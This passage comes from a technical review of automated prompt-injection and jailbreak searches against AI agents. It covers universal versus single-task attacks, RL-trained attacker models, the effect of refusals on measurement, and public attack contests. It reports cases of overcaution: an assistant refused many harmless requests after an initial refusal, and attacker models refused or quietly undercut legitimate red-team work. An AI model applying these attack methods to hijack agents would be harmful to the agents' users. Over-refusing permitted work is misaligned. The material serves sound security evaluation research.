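Hofer and colleagues similarly compared single-task and universal searches on tool-using agents. In each of AgentDojo's four environments, they paired five user tasks with four attacker goals, giving 80 pairs in total. A single-task search wrote a text for one pair, while a universal search wrote a reusable wrapper that could go around any attacker goal. The universal search practised on 18 pairs from three environments. The researchers left out the fourth, a travel agency, to test whether the wrapper would work in a new environment.

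Each kind of search was run separately with TAP and with GCG, the gradient-based method described earlier. GCG needs the model's weights, while TAP needs only the model's replies. Each search was run four times, and every resulting text was tested six times. The total hours below are calculated from the reported averages for one run.

| Search | Hours per run | Runs to cover 80 pairs with four seeds | Total hours | Success per trial on Qwen3-4B |
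|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, single-task | 0.6 | 320 | 192 | 44.6% |
| TAP, universal | 2.4 | 4 | 9.6 | 45.2% |
| GCG, single-task | 1.5 | 320 | 480 | 23.0% |
| GCG, universal | 21.9 | 4 | 88 | 24.1% |

A universal run took longer than a single-task run, but it covered all 80 pairs, so universal TAP matched the single-task version in about a twentieth of the total time. TAP used more compute than the hours indicate, because its attacker model, GPT-5, ran on OpenAI's servers rather than the researchers' own hardware.

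GCG did worse than TAP despite scoring about 2,000 times as many candidates per single-task run. The gradients seem to have added little. In a test on two environments, a version that chose token replacements at random succeeded in about 33% of trials, compared with 25% for the version guided by gradients. Texts that GCG developed on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a success rate below 2% on GPT-5, so searching on the small model did not replace searching against the real target.

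Against GPT-5 itself, the universal texts succeeded in 4.7% of trials and broke 30% of pairs within four runs, as noted earlier. The single-task texts had nearly the same success rate per trial, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of the pairs.

Both per-trial rates cover 1,920 trials (80 pairs × four runs × six tests), so each search had roughly 90 successes. The single-task successes fell on about 11 pairs and the universal ones on 24. If one success in 24 trials is enough to count a pair as broken, single-task texts succeeded on average in about eight of 24 trials on the pairs they broke, and universal texts in about four. Universal texts therefore broke more pairs but worked less reliably on them. A team that wants to know how many tasks are vulnerable learns more from the universal search, but it would miss this difference if it looked only at success per trial.

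On GPT-5, the universal texts never worked in the travel environment, so all 24 broken pairs came from the three environments used for practice. On Qwen3-4B, however, they worked almost as well in the travel environment as elsewhere.

Testing a text on many tasks also gives the search better information. *AutoDojo* scores each text by the number of user tasks on which it works, because the result from a single task cannot distinguish a lucky text from a reliable one. If a text has a 10% chance of working on each of 18 tasks, a test on one task will usually fail, but a test on all 18 will produce at least one success 85% of the time. However, each text then uses 18 attempts.

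Hofer and colleagues suggest that spending compute on varied restarts may work better than refining one text for longer. Their four runs broke more pairs than one would have, which is consistent with this suggestion but doesn't test it, because they didn't compare the four runs with a single run four times as long. In the Go-Explore study, three short searches also beat a long one, but the long search had stalled without calling a tool.

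### A stronger model writing the attacks

Hofer and colleagues repeated the TAP experiments with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model instead of GPT-5, keeping everything else the same. The table gives success per trial.

| Search | Target | GPT-5-mini attacking | GPT-5 attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Single-task | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Universal | Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
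| Universal | GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker helped moderately in single-task searches, but it raised the success of universal attacks, which use one text for many tasks, almost twelvefold on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues explain that a text for many tasks is harder to write, and that the weaker attacker, GPT-5-mini, tended to find ideas that worked on only a few. GPT-5-mini also refused to write attacks more often, which could account for some of the gap.

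The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on the attacker. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, single-task searches looked far better than the universal search. With GPT-5, the universal search had the same success rate as single-task searches, took much less time and broke twice as many pairs on the harder target. The swarm study gives a more extreme example, in which a stronger Gemini attacker broke 13% of the scenarios and three weaker ones broke none.

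A capable attacker can also succeed often with few attempts. *AutoDojo* uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose earlier failures and write one new text in each of six rounds. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, it succeeded in 52.4% of cases, while the best of four earlier methods reached 23.1% with the same number of target runs. But its search started from texts written by two of those methods, and the six rounds do not include the work of producing them. The two earlier methods that train an attacker model also generally did better with their full training.

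### Training the attacker before the search

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an attacker model. For each practice scenario, the model writes a group of texts and the program tries them all on a target. Training then makes the model more likely to write texts like those that scored above the group's average. If every text fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

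This makes robust targets hard to train against. If each text has a chance *s* of working and the group contains *K* texts, the chance that the group includes both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ.

If each group has eight texts and each text has a 10% chance of success, the model learns something from 57% of groups. If the chance is 0.1%, it learns something from fewer than 1%.

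RL-Hammer, an attack method from 2025, is meant to avoid this by training the attacker against a weak target and a strong one together, so that some texts succeed early on. Yin and colleagues, who developed the rival PISmith method, object that this increases the computation needed for training without solving the problem. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which presents a defence against injections, reports using RL-Hammer to test its own model. Each target had a separate attacker, trained on five A100 GPUs. The attacker went through 310 practice cases 20 times, writing eight texts for each case on every pass. That comes to 49,600 practice texts per attacker, while ten attempts on each of the 100 test cases would have added only 1,000.

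*Learning to Inject* (2026) describes a method that trains on one pair of user task and attacker goal at a time, until the attack succeeds without disrupting the user's task or the method reaches a query limit. Because this training is the search for an attack on that pair, all of it should count toward the pair's budget.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) dealt with the lack of early successes by training one attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. Before each stage, they checked that the attacker already succeeded occasionally against the next target. The attacker was an open model with four billion parameters, and the final target was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They trained on part of AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection scenarios, and tested on all of it with ten texts per scenario.

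| Targets used in training, in order | Success per attempt on GPT-5.6-Terra | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Every row has the same number of counted attempts, so the difference comes entirely from training. The choice of early targets also mattered. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, an attacker that had started on GPT-5-nano succeeded in 87.5% of scenarios within ten attempts, while one that had started on the weaker GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 1.4%.

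The attacker trained only against GPT-5.6-Terra failed on all 5,600 attempts. As in the swarm study, these failures gave little information about how better attackers would do.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. While reasoning, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. Outside attackers don't have access to the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI's attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before committing to a final version, so a count of final attacks would leave out both the training and all these trials.

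OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's later attacker, GPT-Red, used as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text. GPT-Red learned by self-play. It earned rewards for successful attacks, while a varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

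In a copy of an earlier attack contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or how much time each side had, so the gap could reflect extra attempts or time as well as skill. In a separate test of ten scenarios, GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent in more scenarios, and with fewer tokens, than GPT-5.5 did when simply instructed to attack. The token count excludes training, which probably took far more compute than attacking ten scenarios.

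OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is good evidence of resistance to GPT-Red, but other attackers may find different weaknesses. The small attacker from *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in 45% of its scenarios against GPT-5.6-Terra, though that test used a different model and indirect injections.

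### Spreading the cost of training

A trained attacker is expensive to create but can be cheap to reuse. If training takes *R* runs of the target, the team uses the attacker on *m* scenarios, and each scenario gets *k* attempts, then

target runs per scenario = *R*/*m* + *k*.

If training an attacker takes 50,000 runs and each scenario then gets ten attempts, the total averages 510 runs per scenario for 100 scenarios but only 15 for 10,000. If an untrained search needs 100 attempts per scenario to do equally well, the trained attacker uses fewer runs overall from about 556 scenarios onward. Reporting only "ten attempts" would hide this difference. Counting only target runs also leaves out the computation needed to update the attacker model, so a full comparison would report that computation too, in money or GPU time.

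Reusing a trained attacker depends on whether its skill carries over to new targets. In *Climbing the Hill*, the attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 22% to 95% of scenarios on six models it had never practised on, including 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna. It also succeeded in 29.9% of AgentDojo's scenarios on GPT-5.6-Terra without any practice on that benchmark. The untrained version succeeded in almost no scenarios. The GCG texts failed on GPT-5, probably because they are fixed, whereas a trained model can write a new text for each situation.

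A little more training can also update an old attacker. On Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, further training raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. When Yin and colleagues tried the updated attacker on version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections, it still succeeded in 73.9% of scenarios. The compute used for the first training run could therefore serve for several generations of a model, unless new defences make the attacker obsolete.

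Other methods spread the compute used in a search over later attacks by saving what the search learned instead of training a model. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an attacker model proposes an explanation of why an agent might be vulnerable, tests it, and saves it only after repeated tests confirm it. The researchers then used the saved explanations to write one attack for each new scenario, with no retries. They tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running on three models, in three collections of scenarios that included direct and indirect attacks.

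Mao and colleagues' method succeeded in 47.0% of new scenarios on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods. They report the attempts used for discovery separately from the final attacks on those scenarios. Across all 18 combinations of agent, model and collection, their method used 1,228 discovery attempts and the best rival used 1,743. On AgentDyn, where all the attacks are indirect injections, their method succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios on Claude Code, where no rival exceeded 11.3%, and in 20.2% on Codex, where no rival exceeded 6.6%.

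Success during discovery was a poor guide to success on new scenarios. When the researchers removed the part of the system that regularly reviews the saved explanations, the success rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points during discovery (from 74.0% to 72.5%) but by 17.8 points on new scenarios.

Counting discovery attempts separately still doesn't make the comparison fully equal. Mao and colleagues ran discovery with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using several model calls to plan and review each attempt, while the rival methods used Qwen 3.7 Max to write their attempts. Mao and colleagues' method needed fewer attempts, but it may have used more compute on each one.

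## How refusals by the target and the attacker change what is found

A search can use up much of its budget on attempts that reveal little because the target, the attacker model, or a filter around either one refuses them. A results table may list all of these refusals as failed attacks, although some give no evidence about the target.

### Where an attempt can stop

In a target refusal, the agent receives an attack and declines to act on it. The attempt uses one run of the target and shows only that this target declined this text on this occasion. An attacker refusal happens earlier, when the attacker model declines to write the attack. This sometimes happens because many attacker models are general-purpose models trained to withhold harmful content. The program still pays for the attacker model's tokens, but the target receives no attack.

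A filter on either the target or the attacker model can stop an attempt. If a developer puts one in front of the target, it is part of the product, and real attackers would face it too. The company that supplies the attacker model may also run a filter to prevent misuse of its service. A block by that filter gives no information about the target, since a real attacker could use a different model.

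A failure rate alone does not show whether a filter or the model itself stopped an attack. Zhang and colleagues, who studied chat jailbreaks and not agents, made 10,000 attempts on the small open model Gemma-2-9B under each of two defences. With a separate filter in front of the model, 95.6% of attempts failed. The filter blocked 92.5% of all attempts, and the model itself declined the other 3%. The second defence, SAGE, has no filter and asks the model to assess each request before answering it. Under SAGE, 99.8% of attempts failed, all because of the model's own reply.

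### Why refusals leave a search without direction

An adaptive search depends on differences between failed attempts. If one text came closer to working than another, the program can build on the closer one. Refusals remove most of these differences, because the agent calls no tools and gives much the same reply whatever the text was.

In the Go-Explore study, a signature that recorded only tool calls put different refused requests in the same cell. Bhatt and colleagues state that this merged 96% of attack intentions into one cell, but they don't explain how they measured it. When nearly everything shares one cell, the program has only one place to return to.

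Adding the latest messages to the signature, as the full-intent version does, separates the cells again, but by what the program sent rather than by how the agent responded. Two different requests that the agent refuses then count as two discoveries, and the archive grows without providing a basis for choosing between them.

Information theory gives a measure of the loss. If the target refuses a share *r* of attempts, learning whether it refused a given attempt provides on average

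−*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when *r* is 50%, about 0.47 bits at 90% and only 0.08 bits at 99%.

Identical refusals can also make the check that Zhang and colleagues recommended, counting the target's distinct responses, unreliable. If a filter always returns the same message, the count is low even if every attack text was different. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low count as a warning, not as proof of a fault.

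### Partial credit and false alarms

Partial-credit scoring restores some of the missing differences between failed attempts. In the tree search by Hofer and colleagues, a scorer rated from 1 to 10 how far the agent's first response showed an intention to follow the planted instruction. An agent that started to comply and then made a mistake scored higher than one that ignored the instruction.

This scorer's drawback is false alarms. It missed no real successes, but only about half of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% of those on GPT-5. Its verdicts on GPT-5 were correct 85.9% of the time. Together, these figures imply that about 6% of the attacks on GPT-5 worked, while the scorer flagged about 20%. Because real successes on GPT-5 were so rare, most of the flagged attacks were false alarms.

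False alarms can also end a search too early. Hofer and colleagues' program stopped searching once the average score passed a threshold, so it could stop on a false success before finding a real one.

A second scorer can help if it makes different mistakes. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a paper on AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, argue that this is the only economical remedy for a noisy scorer. When two scorers err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. On GPT-5, the scorer flagged all the real successes and about 15% of the failures, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.7. An equally good, fully independent second scorer would raise the ratio to about 45, and about 74% of the attacks that both flagged would be real. If the second scorer repeated all the first one's mistakes, that share would stay at 29%. AgentDojo's own check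 avoids shared mistakes of this kind because it doesn't use a language model.

### How refusals slow a search

Let *r* be the share of attempts that the target refuses, and *h* the share of the remaining attempts that succeed. Then

success per attempt ≈ (1 − *r*) × *h*.

Zhang and colleagues measured both parts on four chat models defended by SAGE, with 100 attempts on each of 100 harmful requests.

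| Target | Refused | Success among attempts not refused | Success among all attempts | Requests broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 6.7% | 4.69% | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.7% | 9.7% | 3.16% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 33.4% | 1.77% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.3% | 8.1% | 0.22% | 15% |

The formula is approximate because the researchers identified refusals by typical phrases near the start of a reply, and a model can open with a refusal and then comply. On Qwen2.5-7B, 31% of the successes began with a refusal, so the formula gives 1.2% instead of the measured 1.77%. A program that discarded replies based on their opening words would have missed those successes.

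Whether more time makes up for refusals depends on how the refusals are spread. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed when the target doesn't refuse them. The table shows the share of scenarios broken in four invented cases.

| What the target refuses | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of attempts, at random | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99% of attempts, at random | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
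| Every attempt in 90% of scenarios, none in the rest | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Every attempt in 99% of scenarios, none in the rest | 0.7% | 1% | 1% |

In the first two rows, the target decides independently on each attempt whether to refuse. Raising refusals from 90% to 99% divides the success rate by ten, which ten times as many attempts can offset. In the last two rows, the target always refuses in some scenarios, and no number of attempts will succeed in those. The overall refusal rate is 90% in both the first and third rows, so a team can't tell from that rate alone whether a longer search would help. It would need to check whether the target sometimes refuses and sometimes proceeds within the same scenario. More time also doesn't help if *h* is zero, however rarely the target refuses.

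Zhang and colleagues tested how much random variation mattered by setting the models to choose the most likely next token every time, which makes their replies nearly repeatable. The attack sent the same text on all 100 attempts. In this separate round of tests, the number of requests broken out of 100 changed as follows:

| Target | No defence, normal variation | No defence, almost none | SAGE, normal variation | SAGE, almost none |
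|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 | 81 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 86 | 17 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 | 74 | 12 | 0 |

Removing the variation had a much larger proportional effect under SAGE than without a defence. This suggests that repeated attempts had often worked because the model refused on some attempts but not others. Removing the variation had less effect under a different defence, in which a separate model screened each request and always gave the same request the same verdict. On Llama-3.3-70B, however, the difference between the two defences could be due to chance.

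Resending the same text is much less useful when a filter gives it the same verdict each time. For each of 100 requests, Zhang and colleagues sent one text 100 times to a model protected by the filter Llama Guard 3. The filter blocked every copy for 86 requests, passed every copy for 10 and varied on four. The attack succeeded on 13 requests, compared with 57 when they varied the wording but kept the same general format. More attempts against such a filter therefore help mainly if the search also changes the text.

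Refusals may use less compute than a count of attempts suggests, because an agent that declines before calling any tool uses fewer tokens than one that works through a whole task. Suppose a refusal uses a tenth as many tokens as a full run. If the agent refuses 99% of attempts, 100 attempts consist of 99 refusals and one full run, and together they use as many tokens as 10.9 full runs (99 × 0.1 + 1). At a 90% refusal rate, 10 attempts use as many tokens as 1.9 full runs.

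### Systems that keep refusing

A refusal can also help an attacker write its next request. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI coding assistants that several teams had hardened against attack for a competition. The attacks came from the user rather than through indirect prompt injection. When an assistant refused a request, the attacking program asked it why and used weaknesses in the explanation to write a new request.

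On two assistants that sometimes revealed their reasoning, this follow-up raised the attack success rate by 23% and 39% in the first practice round and by 26% and 18% in the second. The gains were only 6% and 7% on an assistant that rejected everything after its first refusal.

When a target rarely complies after an initial refusal, counting messages exaggerates the size of the search. Ten conversations of ten messages contain 100 messages, but if the target refuses the opening request in all ten, the other 90 messages test almost nothing. An automated search that spends most of its budget on follow-ups would find little more than one that ends each conversation at the first refusal.

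The assistant's users paid for this protection. In the second round, it also rejected 51 of 122 harmless requests that came after a refusal.

### When the attacker model refuses

Hofer and colleagues saw three kinds of attacker refusal in their searches for attacks on tool-using agents. In a direct refusal, the attacker model's reply breaks the required format and stalls the search. In what they call a normal refusal, the reply has the right format but contains a polite refusal where the attack should be. In the third kind, a self-disclosing injection, the attacker model writes text that warns the target not to trust it.

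To reduce refusals, the researchers changed the attacker model's instructions and the scoring. They measured the effect with GPT-5-mini as the attacker model:

| Final output of the search | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No attack text, because of a direct refusal | 37% | 2% |
| Refusal text in the right format | 10% | 21% |
| Total | about 47% | about 23% |

These figures count refusals only where no branch of the search had found a successful attack, so they are not the share of all attempts that the attacker model refused.

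The total halved, but refusals in the right format doubled, and these are harder to notice than empty outputs. The program can send such a refusal to the target like any other candidate and record a failed attack when the agent carries on with its user's task. A self-disclosing injection is even more misleading, because the attacker model's warning may explain the target's apparent resistance. Checking a sample of failed texts by hand would reveal both problems.

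GPT-5 refused less than GPT-5-mini when writing attacks, which Hofer and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to follow complex instructions. But stronger models do not always refuse less. In Yang and colleagues' tests on web application flaws, GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its scheduled attempts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the provider's safeguards in one place and call it a policy refusal in another, so it is unclear whether the model or an outside filter stopped the attempts.

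Yang and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra unranked because nobody had learned whether it could find the flaws. A score of zero would have tied it with four systems that made all 20 attempts and failed every time.

### What a high refusal rate proves

Refusals do protect users. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, at most 0.6% of the replies that opened with a refusal then gave a harmful answer. Models that refused more often under SAGE also tended to be jailbroken on fewer requests. If a model refuses 99% of attempts, an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average to get one past the refusals, and an attacker who must email each attempt may be noticed long before that. On this view, a search that finds only refusals has measured a real defence.

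But if the target refuses all 100 attempts, such a search has measured only *r* and cannot estimate *h*. The rule of three still limits the success rate of similar attempts to about 3%, but a better attacker might write texts that the target rarely refuses, and its success would then depend mostly on *h*. Under SAGE, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would have looked equally safe from their refusal rates alone, which were almost the same, but Qwen gave a harmful answer four times as often when it did not refuse.

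A poor search makes this problem worse because crude messages provoke refusals. An agent might refuse every suspicious message like those the Go-Explore program sent, but still obey a planted instruction it encounters during a normal task.

The refusal rate can also be a poor guide when comparing defences. Xu and colleagues tested three ways of making a coding model avoid insecure code: a separate guard model, circuit breaking and deliberative alignment. Circuit breaking trains a model to produce garbled output when it detects danger, which the researchers counted as a refusal. In deliberative alignment, the model checks its reasoning against written safety rules.

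| Defence | Refused risky requests | Refused harmless requests | Attack success: completing code | Attack success: revising code | Attack success: writing new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 61% | 46% | 15% | 44% | 15% |
| Circuit breaking | 68% | 58% | 37% | 4% | 30% |
| Deliberative alignment | 2% | 0% | 13% | 16% | 17% |

The model with deliberative alignment refused almost nothing, yet in most cases attacks on it succeeded less often than attacks on the other two. The model with circuit breaking did best on revising code, but only because it refused most of those requests. These results come from coding help, where a model can respond to a risky request with secure code. An agent that reads a planted instruction can similarly ignore it and finish the user's task. Agents that do this well would rarely refuse and still be hard to attack.

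### Recognising harm and resisting instructions

An agent that refuses a planted instruction to send money to a criminal may have recognised that the action was harmful, or that the instruction didn't come from its user. Recognising harm would not stop it from following a planted instruction to book an unwanted dentist's appointment, because the booking is harmless in itself. A test that uses only dangerous goals can therefore make an agent look more resistant to injection than it is.

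Kurakin and colleagues avoided this in the swarm study by using harmless goals, such as recording vital signs, so Gemini 4 Argon's resistance probably owed little to recognising dangerous requests. But an agent that follows a planted request to record vital signs might still refuse one to delete a company's files, so the study may overstate the risk of the most serious harm.

Hofer and colleagues describe a useful control in AgentDojo for tests with other goals. It can give the agent the attacker's goal as though the user had asked for it. If the agent does the task for the user but not when the request is planted, it has resisted the injection. If it fails in both cases, it may be refusing because of the content or may be unable to do the task, so the scenario reveals little about its resistance to injection.

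### Which refusals are missing data

A refusal by the target is a test outcome and counts as a failed attack. A block by the target's own filter is also an outcome if the team is testing the whole product. If the team is testing how well the model would do without the filter, the block is missing data, because the model never saw the text. Refusals by the attacker model and blocks by its supplier are missing data in both cases.

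Suppose a team tests 100 scenarios. The attack works in 12 and fails in 48, and in the other 40 the attacker model refuses to write an attack. Counting the refusals as failures gives a success rate of 12%, and leaving them out gives 12 of 60, or 20%. Neither figure is reliable, because the attacker model probably refused the most harmful goals, and the target may handle those differently from the rest. The rate across all 100 scenarios could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 40 missing attacks would have worked, to 52%, if all of them would have.

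The same calculation applies to Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which eight of 160 scheduled attempts succeeded and safeguards blocked 21. The success rate is 5.0% of scheduled attempts, or 5.8% of the 139 that ran. If all the blocked attempts had succeeded, the rate would have been 18% of scheduled attempts. The paper isn't fully consistent in how it counts blocked attempts. Its 20% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is four successes out of 20, which counts the model's one blocked attempt as a failure.

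Data can also go missing during scoring. Noumi and colleagues warn against recording a response as "attack failed" when the scorer could not evaluate it. They argue that this biases every later figure and happens most often with the most evasive and severe responses.

A technical fault can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found that their scoring software recorded a reply as safe whenever its call to the judge model failed, so an outage or an exhausted quota would look like a strong defence. They therefore checked whether every test had its full 10,000 judgments, and found two that were missing 44 and 102. In the first, every affected request had already been broken on another attempt, so the missing judgments could not change the result. In the second, they could change the outcome for only one request, so either 83 or 84 of the 100 requests were broken.

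## Public attack contests and company test reports

Attacker models sometimes refuse to write attacks, but this is rarely a problem in public contests, where people write the attacks and win money for the ones that work. Contests can also be very large. One produced 1.8 million attempts, about six times as many as the largest AgentDojo search described earlier. But nobody plans how contestants distribute their attempts, so the success rates are hard to interpret. Companies control the budgets of their own tests but often leave part of the budget out of the figures they publish.

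### 1.8 million attempts in a month

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran a public attack contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios used simulated tools, and contestants did not know which model they were attacking. They could type attacks as the user or plant them in content the agent would read. Automatic judges gave immediate verdicts, which contestants could appeal to human experts. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a target.

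More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4% of the total. The paper reports a higher average attack success rate of 12.7%. That rate is calculated from user sessions, which can each contain several attempts, and this may explain the difference.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For attacks meant to trigger a forbidden action, the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These results seem to conflict with the earlier point that injections are harder to carry out than jailbreaks, but the success rates for the two kinds of attack don't come from equally hard tasks. The direct attacks were also aimed at agents with tools, and contestants chose which kind of attack to use and where.

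Every model eventually broke its rules in every category of behaviour that the contest tested. Contestants averaged about 1,860 attempts on each of the 968 combinations of model and scenario, compared with at most 320 per scenario in the swarm study. The number varied between combinations, since Gray Swan added scenarios in four weekly waves and some models joined late.

### Ten queries, after 1.8 million

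Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, ART, from the successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter automatic judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. When they tried these attacks on 19 models, a single query succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. On most models, attacks succeeded in nearly all scenarios within ten queries, and in most of the rest within 100.

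These numbers apply to an attacker who already has the collection. The contestants made about 380 attempts for every attack that the benchmark kept, and the count of ten queries excludes that work, just as a count of final attempts excludes the training of an attacker model. The attacks are also fixed and were not improved after failures, so the gain from one query to ten comes from trying other texts and from variation in the agent's replies.

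The low query count still matters to anyone who runs an agent, because attackers can also share and reuse texts. The collection also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. But an attacker without such a collection might need far more than ten queries.

### A contest for indirect injections only

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a second Gray Swan contest. It lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000, and its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The targets included agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Four of the 41 scenarios belonged to a trial round, which the results exclude.

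To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. The published success rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents were hijacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so its overall rate was 8.5%.

Contestants made 8,648 successful attacks, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because they could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. An attempt that worked but was never submitted counted as a failure. The organisers also removed exact repeats against the same model and scenario, so the rate mostly reflects new texts rather than retries of old ones.

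The most and least resistant models compare as follows:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Average attempts per scenario | about 320 | about 530 |
| Success per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |

Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of its scenarios. They would have broken it in about 80% if every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and they had spread their attempts evenly across scenarios. Either most of the successes came from a few easy scenarios, or contestants concentrated their attempts on some scenarios, and the totals are not detailed enough to tell which.

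NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, stressed in its summary that contestants had broken every model at least once. This is a weak measure of resistance, because even a model with only a 1-in-4,000 chance of failing on each attempt would have a 95% chance of being broken at least once in 12,000 attempts. The share of scenarios broken distinguishes the models much better.

### What uneven effort hides

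Two equally vulnerable agents can have very different success rates per attempt. Suppose each agent has ten scenarios. In one of them an attempt has a 20% chance of success, and in the other nine it has a 0.1% chance. Contestants make 10,000 attempts on each agent but divide them differently:

| How contestants divide the attempts | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken, on average |
|---|---|---|
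| 1,000 on each scenario | 2.1% | 6.7 |
| 9,000 on the easy one, 1,000 across the rest | 18% | 1.9 |

The second agent looks almost nine times as vulnerable as the first when measured by success rate per attempt, but less than a third as vulnerable when measured by the number of scenarios broken. Neither figure reflects a real difference between the agents. Prizes for the number of successes encourage results like the second agent's, because a contestant who finds an easy scenario earns more by continuing to attack it.

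Participants' skill and a model's entry date can also distort the rate. A small group of skilled participants accounted for much of the second contest's results. OpenAI's o3 joined the first contest late, when contestants could reuse attacks that had already worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated o3's rate.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences between models are mostly real. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher or lower attack success rates. This suggests that uneven numbers of attackers don't explain the differences, but it doesn't show how the attackers divided their attempts among scenarios.

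A follow-up experiment provides better evidence. It tested the same 2,679 successful attacks on every model, except that models unable to process images skipped the computer-use attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, fewer than against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) or Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B (53%). Its poor contest result may therefore partly reflect which models people chose to attack. The follow-up is also biased, because most of its attacks had originally succeeded against the less resistant models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

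The rerun also shows whether a successful attack works again, which a search that stops at the first success cannot show. On the Claude and GPT models, attacks that had succeeded once against a model succeeded against it again at least half the time, so successful attacks in this contest were often repeatable but far from reliable.

### Successes that rise in a straight line

In the second contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues take this to confirm that even the more resistant models stay vulnerable under sustained attack. It shows that contestants kept succeeding, but the count includes repeat successes on scenarios that had already been broken, so the trend would look the same if contestants had stopped finding anything new after the first week.

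Contestants often reused attacks. One person wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on 21 scenarios and nine models. For some models, the curve became steeper once contestants discovered a text that worked in many places. A per-attempt rate measured just before such a discovery would have poorly predicted the rate just after it.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted text, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would usually know less. But the bound doesn't apply to better attackers with the same information, and OpenAI's trained attacker GPT-Red far outperformed people on a copy of an earlier contest.

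### A contest that rewarded speed

In 2026 the competition website Kaggle ran "AI Agent Security: Multi-Step Tool Attacks", in which people entered programs that search for attacks instead of entering individual attacks. The contest used software from the Go-Explore study's authors. One participant's notes, *AI Agent Security (Part 1)*, list OpenAI, Google and the engineering association IEEE as hosts and give the main prize pool as $240,000.

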